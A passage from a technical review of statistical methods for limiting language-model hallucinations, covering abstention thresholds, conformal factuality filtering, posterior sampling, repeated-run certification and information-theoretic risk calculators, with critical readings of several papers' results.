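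The labels matter even more, because a guarantee covers only what they count as an error. Dong and Shinnou counted a TriviaQA answer as right if its text was similar enough to the reference answer, so a false answer can pass if it differs by only a word or a number. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, had a separate language model grade the answers. They also ranked Qwen2.5-7B's TriviaQA answers by semantic entropy, and found that 8.5% of accepted answers were wrong when the system answered 49% of questions. Dong and Shinnou report a similar error rate, 9.1%, with 83% answered. The prompts differed too, but the grading probably explains much of the difference in the share of questions answered.

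Some developers train the model itself to say "I don't know" instead of applying a threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues compared the two approaches when both answered the same share of questions, since a model can always reduce its errors by answering fewer. Training appeared to help, but mainly because it improved the answers. On average, the original model had got wrong about 84% of the questions on which the trained models abstained, and a threshold on semantic entropy did equally well.

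Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models only for accuracy and added a probe with a threshold to decide when to abstain. The error rate was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL, the strongest of three methods that train a model to abstain. The threshold also let them choose the share of questions the model answered, whereas retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed that share by less than five points in eight of nine settings.

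Even a good method that meets a strict error target on one set of questions can miss it badly on another. With accuracy training and semantic entropy, Qwen3-8B answered 46% of TriviaQA questions and got 2.1% of those wrong. On PopQA, which has many questions about obscure subjects, the same method answered 41% and got 47% of those wrong.

### Questions that should not be answered

All these experiments used questions with known answers, but real users also ask questions that have no answer or rest on a false premise. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) tested whether one score could detect both wrong answers and unanswerable questions, using five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. For Gemma 2 2B, confidence based on token probabilities averaged 0.77 on a standardized scale for right answers, −0.23 for wrong answers and −0.05 for unanswerable questions. A confidence threshold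 could therefore separate right answers from wrong ones, but it would treat unanswerable questions much like questions the model got wrong.

A probe trained to detect unanswerable questions had the opposite weakness. Its average scores were 0.90 for right answers, 0.86 for wrong answers and −0.90 for unanswerable questions. It could identify unanswerable questions but could not reliably tell wrong answers from right ones. To control both problems with confidence alone, a developer has to set a threshold so strict that the system also withholds many right answers.

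Wagner instead required each answer to pass both a confidence threshold and an answerability threshold. The aim was to answer at most 15% of unanswerable questions and release at most 50% of wrong answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two thresholds met both limits and kept 12 of the 16 right answers in the test, while a confidence threshold alone kept 5. A single score combining both signals kept 13, but Wagner prefers separate thresholds because they make it clear which problem each one controls.

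The comparison is imprecise because there were only 16 right answers. The 50% limit is also very loose, but the calibration sets were too small to certify a stricter one, with about 20 wrong answers each. When Wagner repeated the process on 100 random splits, Llama-3.1-8B met both limits in 68 and Gemma 2 2B in only 18.

Detecting unanswerable questions is also harder in practice than the first results suggest. The probes had AUROCs of 0.97–0.99, but a classifier that used only the words in the question reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions in the test came from different sources and covered different subjects than the answerable ones. Wagner then used real questions from Reddit, some of which rested on a false premise. The probes' AUROCs fell to 0.69–0.73, and scores based on the model's confidence were close to chance, at 0.50–0.58. On four of the five models, Wagner could certify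 that the system would answer at most 15% of the false-premise questions, but it answered only 9–25% of the sound ones.

When a question contains a false premise, correcting the user may be more helpful than abstaining. When Wagner prompted Llama-3.1-8B to point out false assumptions, it objected to 74% of false premises but also to 57% of sound questions. Giving the instruction only when the probe flagged a question reduced these rates to 42% and 14%.

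### Judges that abstain

The same method can limit errors by a model that judges other models' answers. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a judge without a reference answer first relies on its own knowledge. If its confidence is too low, it tries again with web search results. If its confidence is still too low, it abstains and leaves the case to a person. Badshah and colleagues set both confidence thresholds on labelled data so that the error rate among accepted verdicts would stay below a target.

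When Qwen3-8B judged its own answers to questions from Google users with a lenient 20% error target, searching raised the share it could give verdicts on from 7% to 82%. At a 5% target, the four judges that Badshah and colleagues tested could give verdicts on only 3% to 21% of TriviaQA answers and almost none of the answers to the two harder sets of questions. The observed error rates stayed at or below the targets, although the main results were not corrected for the many pairs of thresholds tried.

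Even a 5% error rate would be too high for a judge that has to measure a hallucination rate of about 1%. The judge is also likely to abstain on harder cases, so a hallucination rate calculated only from the cases it decides could be too low. To estimate the rate for all answers, a tester would need people to label a random sample of the cases the judge left undecided.

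## Removing doubtful claims with conformal prediction

If a long answer contains nine true claims and one false one, a system that can only give or withhold whole answers must either include the false claim or withhold the true ones. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes deleting the doubtful claims and keeping the rest. Its method, conformal factuality, uses conformal prediction to limit how often a filtered answer still contains a false claim.

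### How the filter works

The developer starts with a calibration set of $n$ questions and the model's answers to them. Software, usually another language model, splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a score, which should be higher the more likely the claim is to be true. The most promising score Mohri and Hashimoto tested came from sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many supported the claim. People then label every claim in the calibration answers as true or false.

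For each calibration answer, the developer finds the lowest threshold that leaves only true claims. Suppose an answer has true claims scoring 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 and a false claim scoring 0.70. If the filter keeps only claims that score above the threshold, the lowest threshold that works is 0.70, which also removes the true claim that scored 0.40. An answer with no false claims needs no filtering, so it gets the lowest possible threshold.

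Let $r_i$ be the threshold for calibration answer $i$ and $\alpha$ the share of filtered answers that may contain a false claim. The developer sorts the $n$ thresholds and takes the $k$-th smallest as the cutoff $\hat q$, where

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. In use, the system splits and scores each new answer in the same way, deletes every claim that scores $\hat q$ or less, and has a model join the remaining claims into prose.

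With 99 calibration answers and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the cutoff is the 90th smallest threshold. This cutoff would remove every false claim from 90 of the calibration answers and leave at least one false claim in each of the other nine.

### Why the guarantee holds

A new answer also has a lowest safe threshold, $r_{n+1}$, but nobody knows it because nobody has labelled the claims. The filter removes all the false claims if $r_{n+1}$ is no higher than $\hat q$. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases and no two thresholds are equal, $r_{n+1}$ is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the combined ranking. It falls below $\hat q$ if it takes one of the first $k$ places, so

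$$P(\text{all kept claims are true})=P(r_{n+1}\le\hat q)=\frac{k}{n+1}\ge 1-\alpha.$$

In the example, this probability is 90/100. Rounding up can raise it above the target by at most $1/(n+1)$. Counting how many of five answers support each claim gives many claims the same score, so Mohri and Hashimoto break ties with GPT-4's stated confidence and a little random noise.

As with other conformal methods, the guarantee holds even if the scores are uninformative, but better scores let the system keep more of each answer at the same reliability.

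The guarantee covers only the list of kept claims, not details that the model adds when it joins them into prose. It also does not account for omissions. If filtering removes the warning about alcohol from an answer about a drug, the answer still counts as entirely true, and so does an answer with no claims left.

### How much one calibration set can vary

The 90% in the example is an average over possible calibration sets. If the thresholds have no ties, the share of future answers that are entirely true after filtering follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution across calibration sets. This has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of

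$$\sqrt{\frac{90\times 10}{100^2\times 101}}\approx 0.03,$$

or three percentage points. About 6% of calibration sets would give a cutoff that achieves less than 85%.

A hospital that wants at least 95% confidence in its own cutoff can choose a stricter one, such as the 95th smallest threshold instead of the 90th. The exact binomial calculation used earlier for error rates then gives about 97% confidence that at least 90% of future answers will be entirely true.

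Mohri and Hashimoto had only 50 labelled answers for each of their three tasks. They split each set in half at random 1,000 times, using one half to choose the cutoff and the other to test it. On average, the results closely matched the targets, but the standard deviation was about nine points, partly because the test halves were also small.

The three tasks were writing biographies, answering questions from Google users and solving mathematics problems. The authors labelled the claims themselves after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' earlier labels. Only about a quarter of GPT-4's biographies were entirely true. Filtering raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On the other two tasks, about 75% of answers were entirely true before filtering. Filtering raised this by roughly 15 percentage points, removing about a quarter of the claims from the answers to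 Google users' questions and a tenth from the mathematics solutions.

Deleting a claim does more damage to a chain of reasoning than to a biography. In one mathematics problem, GPT-4 had to add three powers of the imaginary number $i$ and got one of them wrong. The filter removed that step, which left the solution correct but unfinished.

### Guarantees for specified groups

The simplest way to protect a particular group of questions is to calibrate on that group separately. With the hospital's 20 or so calibration questions on rare diseases and $\alpha=0.1$, the cutoff would be the 19th smallest threshold. The guarantee would then hold for rare diseases too, but the rate achieved would vary across calibration sets with a standard deviation of about six points. No cutoff based on 20 examples can guarantee more than 20/21, or about 95%.

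Separate cutoffs are awkward when groups overlap, as when a question concerns both a rare disease and a child. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, handle this by fitting a formula for the cutoff. In its simplest form, the cutoff for a question $x$ is

$$g(x)=\sum_{G}\beta_G\,\mathbf{1}\{x\in G\},$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{x\in G\}$ is 1 if the question belongs to group $G$ and 0 otherwise. A question in two groups therefore gets the sum of their two coefficients. The fitting procedure penalizes a cutoff that is too low for a calibration answer $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. With $\alpha=0.1$, the penalty is nine times as heavy, which pushes the cutoff up until it is high enough for about 90% of answers in each group. The procedure also includes the new question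 in the fit, trying out possible values for its unknown threshold. With a small random adjustment, this gives

$$P(\text{all kept claims are true}\mid x\in G)=1-\alpha$$

for every group on the developer's list.

Cherian and colleagues tested the method on GPT-3.5-Turbo's biographies of people with Wikipedia pages, grouped by how many views the pages received. With one cutoff for everyone, reliability varied with the person's popularity. The group method brought reliability close to the target in each group by deleting more claims about obscure people and fewer about popular ones. The standard was lenient, allowing up to three false claims to remain in each biography. A stricter standard would have left little text because the scores were too weakly related to truth.

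They also trained a weighted combination of four existing scores to keep as many claims as possible. On medical questions with a 90% target, this raised the average share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

### A level that adapts to the question

Even 39% may be too little for a useful answer, so Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability vary from question to question. In their example, a user asks how often a shingles vaccine is required. To guarantee a 90% probability that every remaining claim is true, the method would have to delete nearly the whole answer. It instead keeps almost all of the answer and lowers the guaranteed probability to 63%.

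To choose the level, they first use separate data to predict how low it must be to keep at least 70% of an answer's claims. They then calibrate the cutoff so that the stated probabilities are accurate. For example, of the answers given a probability between 70% and 80%, a share in that range should be entirely true. On the medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and closely matched the observed rates. However, GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled claims as true or false by comparing them with reference answers, many of which a language model had written.

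An accurate probability of 63% helps a reader who can check the answer, but it does not make the answer safe to act on. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that adaptive levels are unsuitable for high-stakes uses that need a fixed guarantee. They keep the level fixed, calibrate each group separately and try to delete fewer true claims by changing how the filter works.

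Noh and colleagues' filter uses several language models to estimate the probability that each claim is true, then multiplies these probabilities together. For four claims with estimated probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.60, the running product, starting with the most probable claim, is 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.54. A cutoff of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. Unlike a cutoff for individual claims, the product accounts for the greater chance of an error in a longer answer. It equals the probability that all the claims included are true only if the estimates are accurate and the claims' errors are independent, but calibration preserves the guarantee even when they are not. In their experiments, the filter kept substantially more claims than earlier conformal methods while meeting the target.

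### Reliable but empty answers

Reliability figures for these filters can mislead because an empty answer usually counts as entirely true, so a filter that deleted everything would score 100%. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, measured how much useful content survives filtering. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation.

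The experiments used biographies of 601 people, 1,050 competition mathematics problems and 1,000 questions from Google users. Each question came with a text containing enough information to answer it, so the results do not include search failures. The experiments tested 13 open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3, SmolLM2 and gpt-oss families, ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, wrote the answers in many of the tests, split answers into claims and labelled the claims.

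Besides the usual reliability figure, Chen and colleagues recorded how many answers had any claims left after filtering, how many of those were entirely true, and whether the remaining text was enough to answer the question. At strict levels, every scoring method kept only a limited share of the true claims. Some answers, especially in mathematics, were inadequate before filtering, and the filter could only make this worse because it never adds information.

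*Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) gives exact figures for the newer GPT-6 Luna and the older Llama 3.1 8B. Both models could search Wikipedia up to three times per question. The table shows results for a 95% target on three sets of questions, including HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The last column is the product of the two before it and estimates how many questions received a non-empty answer that the evidence fully supported.

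| Model | Questions | Claims kept | Answers with any claims left | Of those, fully supported | Fully supported answers per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | HotpotQA | 24% | 36% | 95% | 35 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Google users | 11% | 17% | 89% | 15 |
| GPT-6 Luna | TriviaQA | 43% | 51% | 96% | 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HotpotQA | 27% | 39% | 93% | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Google users | 12% | 21% | 91% | 19 |
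| Llama 3.1 8B | TriviaQA | 39% | 60% | 95% | 57 |

Without the filter, 65% of GPT-6 Luna's answers to Google users' questions were fully supported. With it, users got a fully supported answer to only about 15% of questions. The filter met its 95% target, since about 98% of outputs contained no unsupported claims, but most of those outputs were empty. Of the non-empty answers, 11% still contained an unsupported claim.

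These losses are partly due to the small calibration sets. Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions from each source and repeatedly split them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing. With $n=30$ and a 95% target, $k$ is 30, so the highest-scoring unsupported claim in the calibration set determined the cutoff. The scores were also crude. They measured how closely a claim resembled the retrieved passages, and a false claim on the right subject can score highly. Each model also labelled its own claims, so the labels may have missed errors the model tends to make. A better scorer and more labels might preserve many more answers.

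### Cheaper and better scores

Using a larger model to score the claims did not reliably help. Chen and colleagues found that larger Llama 3 models were better scorers, but larger Qwen3 and SmolLM2 models were not. On one measure of useful content, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did as well as the one with 32 billion. Asking for a numerical score worked better than asking for a yes or no, and averaging several responses helped. Having the scorer reason in writing or highlight evidence did not consistently help.

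Small entailment models, which are trained to decide whether one text supports another, were often as good at scoring claims as the language models that Chen and colleagues used. The best one had only 184 million parameters, and it matched or beat the language models on the biographies. On mathematics, the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty, perhaps because checking a calculation takes more than comparing it with a reference text.

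Chen and colleagues report a compute saving of more than a hundredfold, but their estimates for processing 2,000 tokens give only about 29-fold compared with gpt-oss-20b and 67-fold compared with Qwen3-8B. Many of their tests averaged five responses from the language model, which would raise these ratios to about 150 and 330. At any of these ratios, a deployer with reliable source documents should try a small entailment model before using a large model to check every claim.

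The labels are a weaker part of the study. Two graduate students checked 200 claims from the biographies. gpt-5-nano's labels matched theirs 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. This supports the conclusion that gpt-5-nano labels about as consistently as a person. But a guarantee that 95% of answers are entirely true means little if people disagree about whether about a quarter of the claims are true.

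### Changed claims and plausible falsehoods

The guarantee can also fail when the calibration claims come from a different model. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters for small open models either with 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, which contained claims from GPT-4, or with 50 examples from the model under test. With the GPT-4 examples, reliability could fall below the target, especially when the target was strict. When Qwen3-4B wrote and scored the answers, the drop was largest in mathematics.

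Some entailment scores still met the target for Qwen3-4B, but only by removing many true claims, and they did worse with Llama-3.2-3B. The change of model may not explain the whole drop, because the calibration sets also had different labellers. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled theirs by hand.

In another test, Chen and colleagues left the calibration set unchanged but replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods written by gpt-5-nano. Reliability fell sharply as they raised the share of replaced claims from 10% to 25% and then 50%. This was a severe test because, even at the 10% rate, about 65% of answers with ten true claims would gain at least one falsehood. To make the falsehoods hard to detect, gpt-5-nano also kept rewriting each one until it judged that it could have produced the claim itself.

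Adding similar falsehoods to the calibration set restored the guarantee only when there were enough of them. When falsehoods replaced 25% of the test claims, calibrating with a 10% share of them left reliability far below the target. Calibrating with a 25% share brought reliability back up but left many more answers empty. The scores could not separate the new falsehoods from true claims, so the only safe cutoff removed both. A deployer who expects misleading documents or deliberate attacks therefore can't solve the problem by recalibrating alone.

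### Choosing whole answers instead of deleting claims

Deleting claims can't fix a failed solution, but the same model might succeed on another attempt. In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) generate several complete answers and choose at random among those whose scores pass a threshold. The "posterior" is the model's usual distribution of answers, restricted to those that pass.

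A scoring model estimates the probability that each claim is correct, assuming that the claims before it are correct. The answer's score is the product of these probabilities, so one doubtful step lowers the score of the whole solution. To ensure that some safe output is always available, Emmenegger and colleagues add an abstention, which always passes. They give it a weight $\beta$ and divide the remaining $1-\beta$ equally among $M$ sampled answers. If $A$ of these answers pass the threshold and $F$ of those contain a false claim, the chance of releasing a false answer is

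$$\frac{(1-\beta)F/M}{\beta+(1-\beta)A/M}.$$

The experiments used $\beta = 0.1$ and $M = 20$. If eight of the 20 answers to a question pass and one of those eight contains a false claim, the system releases that one about 10% of the time (0.045/0.46) and abstains about 22% of the time. If no answers pass, it always abstains. Even if all 20 pass, it abstains 10% of the time.

The developer calculates this risk for every calibration question, adds one imaginary question on which the system is certain to fail, and picks the lowest threshold at which the average risk is at most $\alpha$. A stricter threshold can sometimes increase the risk on a question by rejecting a correct answer and leaving a false one, so the calculation uses each question's highest risk at the threshold being considered or any stricter one. If the new question is exchangeable with the calibration questions, the average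 chance of releasing an answer with a false claim is then at most $\alpha$.

Emmenegger and colleagues compared this method with a version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter on 682 biographies and 500 mathematics problems. Llama-3.3-70B wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored them, and GPT-5.4 labelled the claims and judged whether the results were useful. Both methods met their reliability targets.

The gain was clearest in mathematics. With targets of 60% or higher, the filter left a very large share of solutions incomplete. Posterior sampling lost fewer complete solutions as the target rose, even when its abstentions counted as failures. When it answered, stricter targets made the solution more likely to be complete and to reach the right result. Posterior sampling could reject a solution with a bad step and release another that worked, instead of removing the step and leaving a gap.

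The results for biographies were mixed. When posterior sampling produced an answer, its biographies stayed more complete and helpful at strict targets than the filtered ones, but they were slightly less likely to be entirely true. GPT-5.4 also scored a heavily cut biography above "I don't know", so the filter had the higher average score once abstentions counted. The filter may therefore suit a reader who can use a few isolated facts, while posterior sampling may suit someone who needs a complete calculation.

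Posterior sampling also takes more computation, since the system generates 20 answers to each question and scores all their claims. The guarantee is exact when the system chooses from those 20 answers. If it keeps generating answers until one passes, the guarantee is approximate and improves as the number of calibration samples per question grows. In a test with a limit of 50 attempts, Emmenegger and colleagues pessimistically counted every question that reached the limit as a false answer. The method still met its targets with an abstention weight of 0.1, but missed strict targets when the weight was very small. If the model has little information about a person, it may not generate an entirely true biography however many attempts it makes, and the only safe output is then an abstention.

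## Bounds for a single question or context

A pharmacist about to act on one answer wants to know how likely that answer is to be false. Abstention thresholds and conformal filters limit the average error rate over many questions, but no method can guarantee the same limit for every individual question without a further assumption. Researchers have proposed several such assumptions, some much easier to satisfy than others.

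### Why labelled examples are not enough

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure, such as 10 to 15 mmHg. Under a conditional guarantee, each patient's range would have a 95% chance of being right, given that patient's own age, history and symptoms.

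Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can provide this guarantee for every distribution of patients. Barber and colleagues restate the result: a method that did so would have to give ranges of infinite average length to almost every patient whose exact characteristics never recur. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) describes later work that has looked for weaker guarantees that are still possible.

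Similar reasoning applies to a language model. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled questions, all of which the model answered correctly, and receives a new question that is not among them. The labels are consistent both with a model that is always right and with one that is always wrong on the new question but right on everything else. Any system that relies on the labels must therefore treat the new question the same way in both cases. To keep the chance of releasing a false answer below 5% in the second case, it must answer the question less than 5% of the time, so it must do the same in the first case. The same holds for every other unseen question, so the system has to abstain on at least 95% of them, however good the model is.

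Recurring questions are an exception. If one question makes up 1% of the hospital's traffic, about ten of the 1,000 labelled cases will be copies of it, and their labels will show whether the model gets it wrong. A bank could therefore test its most common questions one at a time.

Guaranteeing a low error rate for groups of questions instead of individual questions helps little if the groups can be of any kind. Suppose a developer wants at most 5% errors in every group that makes up at least 10% of questions. An overall error rate of 0.5% is enough, because even if one such group contained all the errors, its error rate would be at most 5%. Barber and colleagues prove that without further assumptions no method can do essentially better than this. To cover every group as small as the 2% of questions about rare diseases, the overall rate would have to be 0.1%. The conformal methods described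 earlier avoid the need for such a low overall rate by covering only a short list of groups named in advance.

A developer can also send any question to the model many times. The guarantee then applies only to the model's random answers to that question. But a person or program still has to judge those answers.

### Running the model many times

Rautenberg and Schippkus (2026), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, consider tasks with a fixed input and a fixed rule for deciding whether an answer is correct. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right and each run is independent, the probability that $N$ runs are all wrong is

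$$(1-p)^N.$$

In one task, the small model Qwen3-4B had to find the sixth word of "She wore a bright red striped shirt to the party." It was right 46% of the time. The probability that ten runs would all be wrong is $0.54^{10}$, or about 0.2%.

But the user needs one answer, and picking one of the ten at random gives the right word only 46% of the time, the same as a single run. Rautenberg and Schippkus therefore add a judge, which accepts right answers with probability $a$ and wrong ones with probability $b$. The system picks at random among the accepted answers. If the judge accepts at least one, the probability that the chosen answer is false is

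$$\frac{(1-p)\,b}{p\,a+(1-p)\,b}.$$

This formula does not contain $N$, so with the simulated judge ($a=0.75$, $b=0.25$), about 28% of the chosen answers in the word task would be false whether the model ran ten or 10,000 times.

Extra runs only make it more likely that the judge accepts an answer. Rautenberg and Schippkus count it as a failure if the judge accepts nothing, and prove that the probability of failure falls exponentially with the number of runs. But if the model can't answer the question, the judge should accept nothing. If $p$ is zero and the judge accepts 1% of wrong answers, there is a 63% chance that it will accept a false answer in 100 runs.

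They reduce the share of false choices by having the judge assess each accepted answer several more times and taking a majority vote. Seventeen votes would cut this share from 28% to about 0.5% if the votes were independent. Their experiment could not test this assumption, because the judge was a program that flipped the correct label at random a quarter of the time. A real judge that accepts a plausible falsehood once may well accept it again. If it always repeated its first verdict, the 17 extra votes would leave the share at 28%. Voting also makes the error problem worse if the judge accepts a particular kind of wrong answer more than half the time.

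The probability $p$ is specific to one question, so a deployer can't replace it with the model's average accuracy. If that average is 90%, the formula gives a one in 100,000 chance of five wrong answers in a row to the same question. But a model that always fails on the same tenth of questions will give five wrong answers in a row to one question in ten.

The approach works best when ordinary software can check an answer. A program that looks up whether a reference exists will accept almost no invented ones, so running the model repeatedly is a reasonable way to find a real reference, if the model ever gives one.

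### Certifying one question with a checker

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, uses repeated runs to decide whether the model is reliable enough to answer a question at all. The developer sets a tolerance $\epsilon$ for the share of invalid answers, an allowed probability $\delta$ of a mistaken decision, and a maximum number of samples. The system generates answers one at a time, and an automatic checker marks each as valid or invalid. After $n$ answers, of which a share $\hat R_n$ are invalid, the system calculates a margin of error, or radius:

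$$r_n=\sqrt{\frac{\ln\left(2\log_2(2n)/\delta\right)}{2n}}.$$

If $\hat R_n+r_n\le\epsilon$, the system certifies the question, generates one more answer and returns it to the user. If $\hat R_n-r_n>\epsilon$, it rejects the question and abstains. Otherwise it generates another answer and checks again. If it reaches the maximum number of answers without a decision, it abstains.

Unlike semantic entropy, this method can catch a falsehood that the model repeats every time, because a good checker will keep marking it invalid and the system will soon reject the question.

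Returning a new, unchecked answer is odd, however, because the system already has answers that passed the checker and could return one of those. With a tolerance of 40%, the new answer may be invalid up to 40% of the time, whereas an answer that passed is invalid only if the checker made a mistake. The certificate would be more useful to someone who had a checker during testing but not afterwards, such as a bank that pays experts to label many answers to one common question.

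Mohandas tested the method on Llama-3.3-70B with $\epsilon=40\%$, $\delta=5\%$ and at most 40 samples per question. The system certified all the easy questions, half the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. It left no question undecided. The paper does not report how many questions were in each group.

The reported sample counts are impossible under the published rule. The easy questions took 9.3 samples on average, but accepting a question takes at least 17, because the radius must fall below 0.4 and is still 0.407 after 16 samples even if every answer is valid. The hard questions took 6.1 samples on average, but rejecting a question takes at least seven invalid answers. Either the experiment used a different rule or the averages are wrong, so the results are weak evidence for the algorithm as written.

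The radius also appears to lack a correction. The system may stop at any time, so the margin has to hold for every $n$ at once. Mohandas attributes the formula to earlier work by Howard and colleagues. A related paper by Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, derives such margins by dividing the samples into stages, for example with each stage twice as long as the one before. Each stage receives a share of the allowed error probability, and the shares must add up to no more than $\delta$. Mohandas's radius corresponds to shares of roughly $\delta$, $\delta/2$, $\delta/3$, $\delta/4$ and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so this argument doesn't prove that the margin holds for all $n$ with 95% confidence.

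Howard and colleagues give a simple formula that does hold for all $n$. For yes-or-no results it becomes

$$r_n=0.85\sqrt{\frac{\ln\ln(2n)+0.72\ln(10.4/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The table compares how many valid answers in a row each method needs before it can certify a question at 95% confidence.

| Method | 40% tolerance | 1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact bound, with the sample size fixed in advance | 6 | 299 |
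| Mohandas | 17 | about 32,300 |
| Howard and colleagues, simple formula | 24 | about 45,000 |

The missing correction makes only a modest difference at these sample sizes. It matters much more that both formulas, like Hoeffding's simple inequality, are very loose when errors are rare. Howard and colleagues recommend their formula only when simplicity is vital. The betting method described earlier needs only 373 valid answers for a 1% tolerance.

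Even 373 answers to one question would be too many for most chatbots. The 40 samples that Mohandas allowed could not certify any tolerance below about 26% and would leave many borderline questions undecided. For example, if the model's true error rate on a question were 30%, certifying it at a 40% tolerance would typically take about 300 samples. The experiment left no questions undecided, which suggests that the model was nearly always right or nearly always wrong on each one.

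The 5% limit on mistaken decisions applies to each question separately, so most of the questions the system certifies could be certified by mistake, as with abstention thresholds. If 1,000 questions all had error rates above the tolerance, the system could wrongly certify up to 50 of them, and users would see answers only to those.

### Information-theoretic risk calculators

Chlon, Karim and Chlon (2025), in *Predictable Compression Failures*, try to calculate whether a model has enough information to answer. They begin with the observation that a model's answer can change when someone rearranges the evidence in its prompt, even if the order should not matter. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the right outcome, averaged over several orderings. Let $p$ be the probability of that outcome under a reference distribution, which represents the truth or the verdict of a checker.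 They prove that the average information needed to move from the model's distribution to the reference, which they call the budget $\Delta$, satisfies

$$\Delta\ge p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are. Its unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits. Raising a probability from 10% to 95% takes at least 1.99 nats, and raising it from 2% to 95% takes at least 3.52.

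This inequality is sound, but the calculators based on it can mislead. They take a measured budget, find the largest $p$ that the inequality allows, and report $1-p$ as the risk of hallucination. With $q=10\%$, a budget of 1 nat allows a success probability of at most 69%, for a reported risk of 31%, and a budget of 2 nats allows 95%, for a reported risk of 5%. These figures are the lowest error rates that the budget permits. The actual error rate could be much higher, because the inequality sets no upper limit on it.

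deepset, a software company, documents an experimental calculator of this kind. In its example, the model correctly names the winners of the 2019 Nobel Prize in Physics and the calculator prints "Risk bound: 0.000". A reader could easily take this to mean that the answer can't be false. It means only that the inequality does not rule out perfect accuracy. The printed details also suggest that the calculator measured the model's decision to answer instead of refusing, which is different from whether the answer was true.

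A developer also needs the reference distribution to apply the inequality to the truth of an answer. In their experiments, Chlon and colleagues took it from the correct answers. In deployment, it would come from a database, a set of software tests or another checker, and Chlon and colleagues exclude questions that have no reliable checker. The lay summary of *Predictable Compression Failures* likewise limits the method to decisions that someone can check, such as yes-or-no questions and multiple choice. But if a database already contains the right option, the system could simply return it.

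The rule for deciding when to answer can also lead the system to answer when the model gives the correct answer a very low probability. The system answers if the measured budget is at least as large as the budget required for the target. When the correct answer is known, the measured budget for each ordering is $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability the model gives that answer, so a lower probability produces a larger budget. If that probability were 2% in every ordering, the measured budget would be 3.91 nats, more than the 3.52 nats required for 95% reliability, and the system would answer.

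The two versions of the paper also report opposite directions for the main experimental effect. Each prompt contained four passages, zero to three of which supported the answer. The 2025 version reports that each extra supporting passage raised the budget by 0.375 nats. The final version reports that it lowered the budget by the same amount, as the formula implies, but still treats a larger budget as a reason to answer.

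The main test of the rule used 528 questions and a version of Gemma-2-9B that Chlon and colleagues had trained on similar material. The system abstained on 24.1% of the questions, and they report a hallucination rate of 0.0–0.7% among the rest. However, only 80.5% of the 401 answers it gave were correct, which means about 78 were wrong. The hallucination rate is lower than this error rate because it used a separate yes-or-no criterion, so the 80.5% is more useful to a deployer who wants to know how often answers are wrong. The rule also used the correct labels to calculate the budget, and these would not be available for a real user's question.

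Chlon and colleagues describe this as a single audit and leave tests on larger and unmodified models to future work. No independent test of the rule seems to have appeared. Such a test would require calculating the risk without the correct answers and then comparing it with the observed error rate.

With the total number of passages held constant, going from no supporting passages to three raised accuracy by 45.6 percentage points and reduced hallucinations by 17.6 points. This is good evidence that relevant documents help, and that the improvement doesn't come from a longer prompt. Rearranging the evidence is a simple way to find fragile answers. In two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, answers varied more as the number of passages grew, but this effect was far weaker in much larger models such as Llama-3.3-70B. An answer that stays the same under every reordering may still be false,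 so the check can expose some errors but can't bound the risk of others.

### Bounding harm by the most cautious hypothesis

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, assume that the system has a list of hypotheses about the world, one of which is true, rather than relying on checking many answers to the same question. Each hypothesis gives a probability of harm for any action in any context. For a medical chatbot, the action might be recommending a dose and the harm an injury to the patient. The system starts with a prior probability for each hypothesis and updates it to a posterior probability as evidence arrives. A guardrail, a separate check on the system's actions, then blocks an action if any hypothesis that is still plausible gives it too high a probability of harm.

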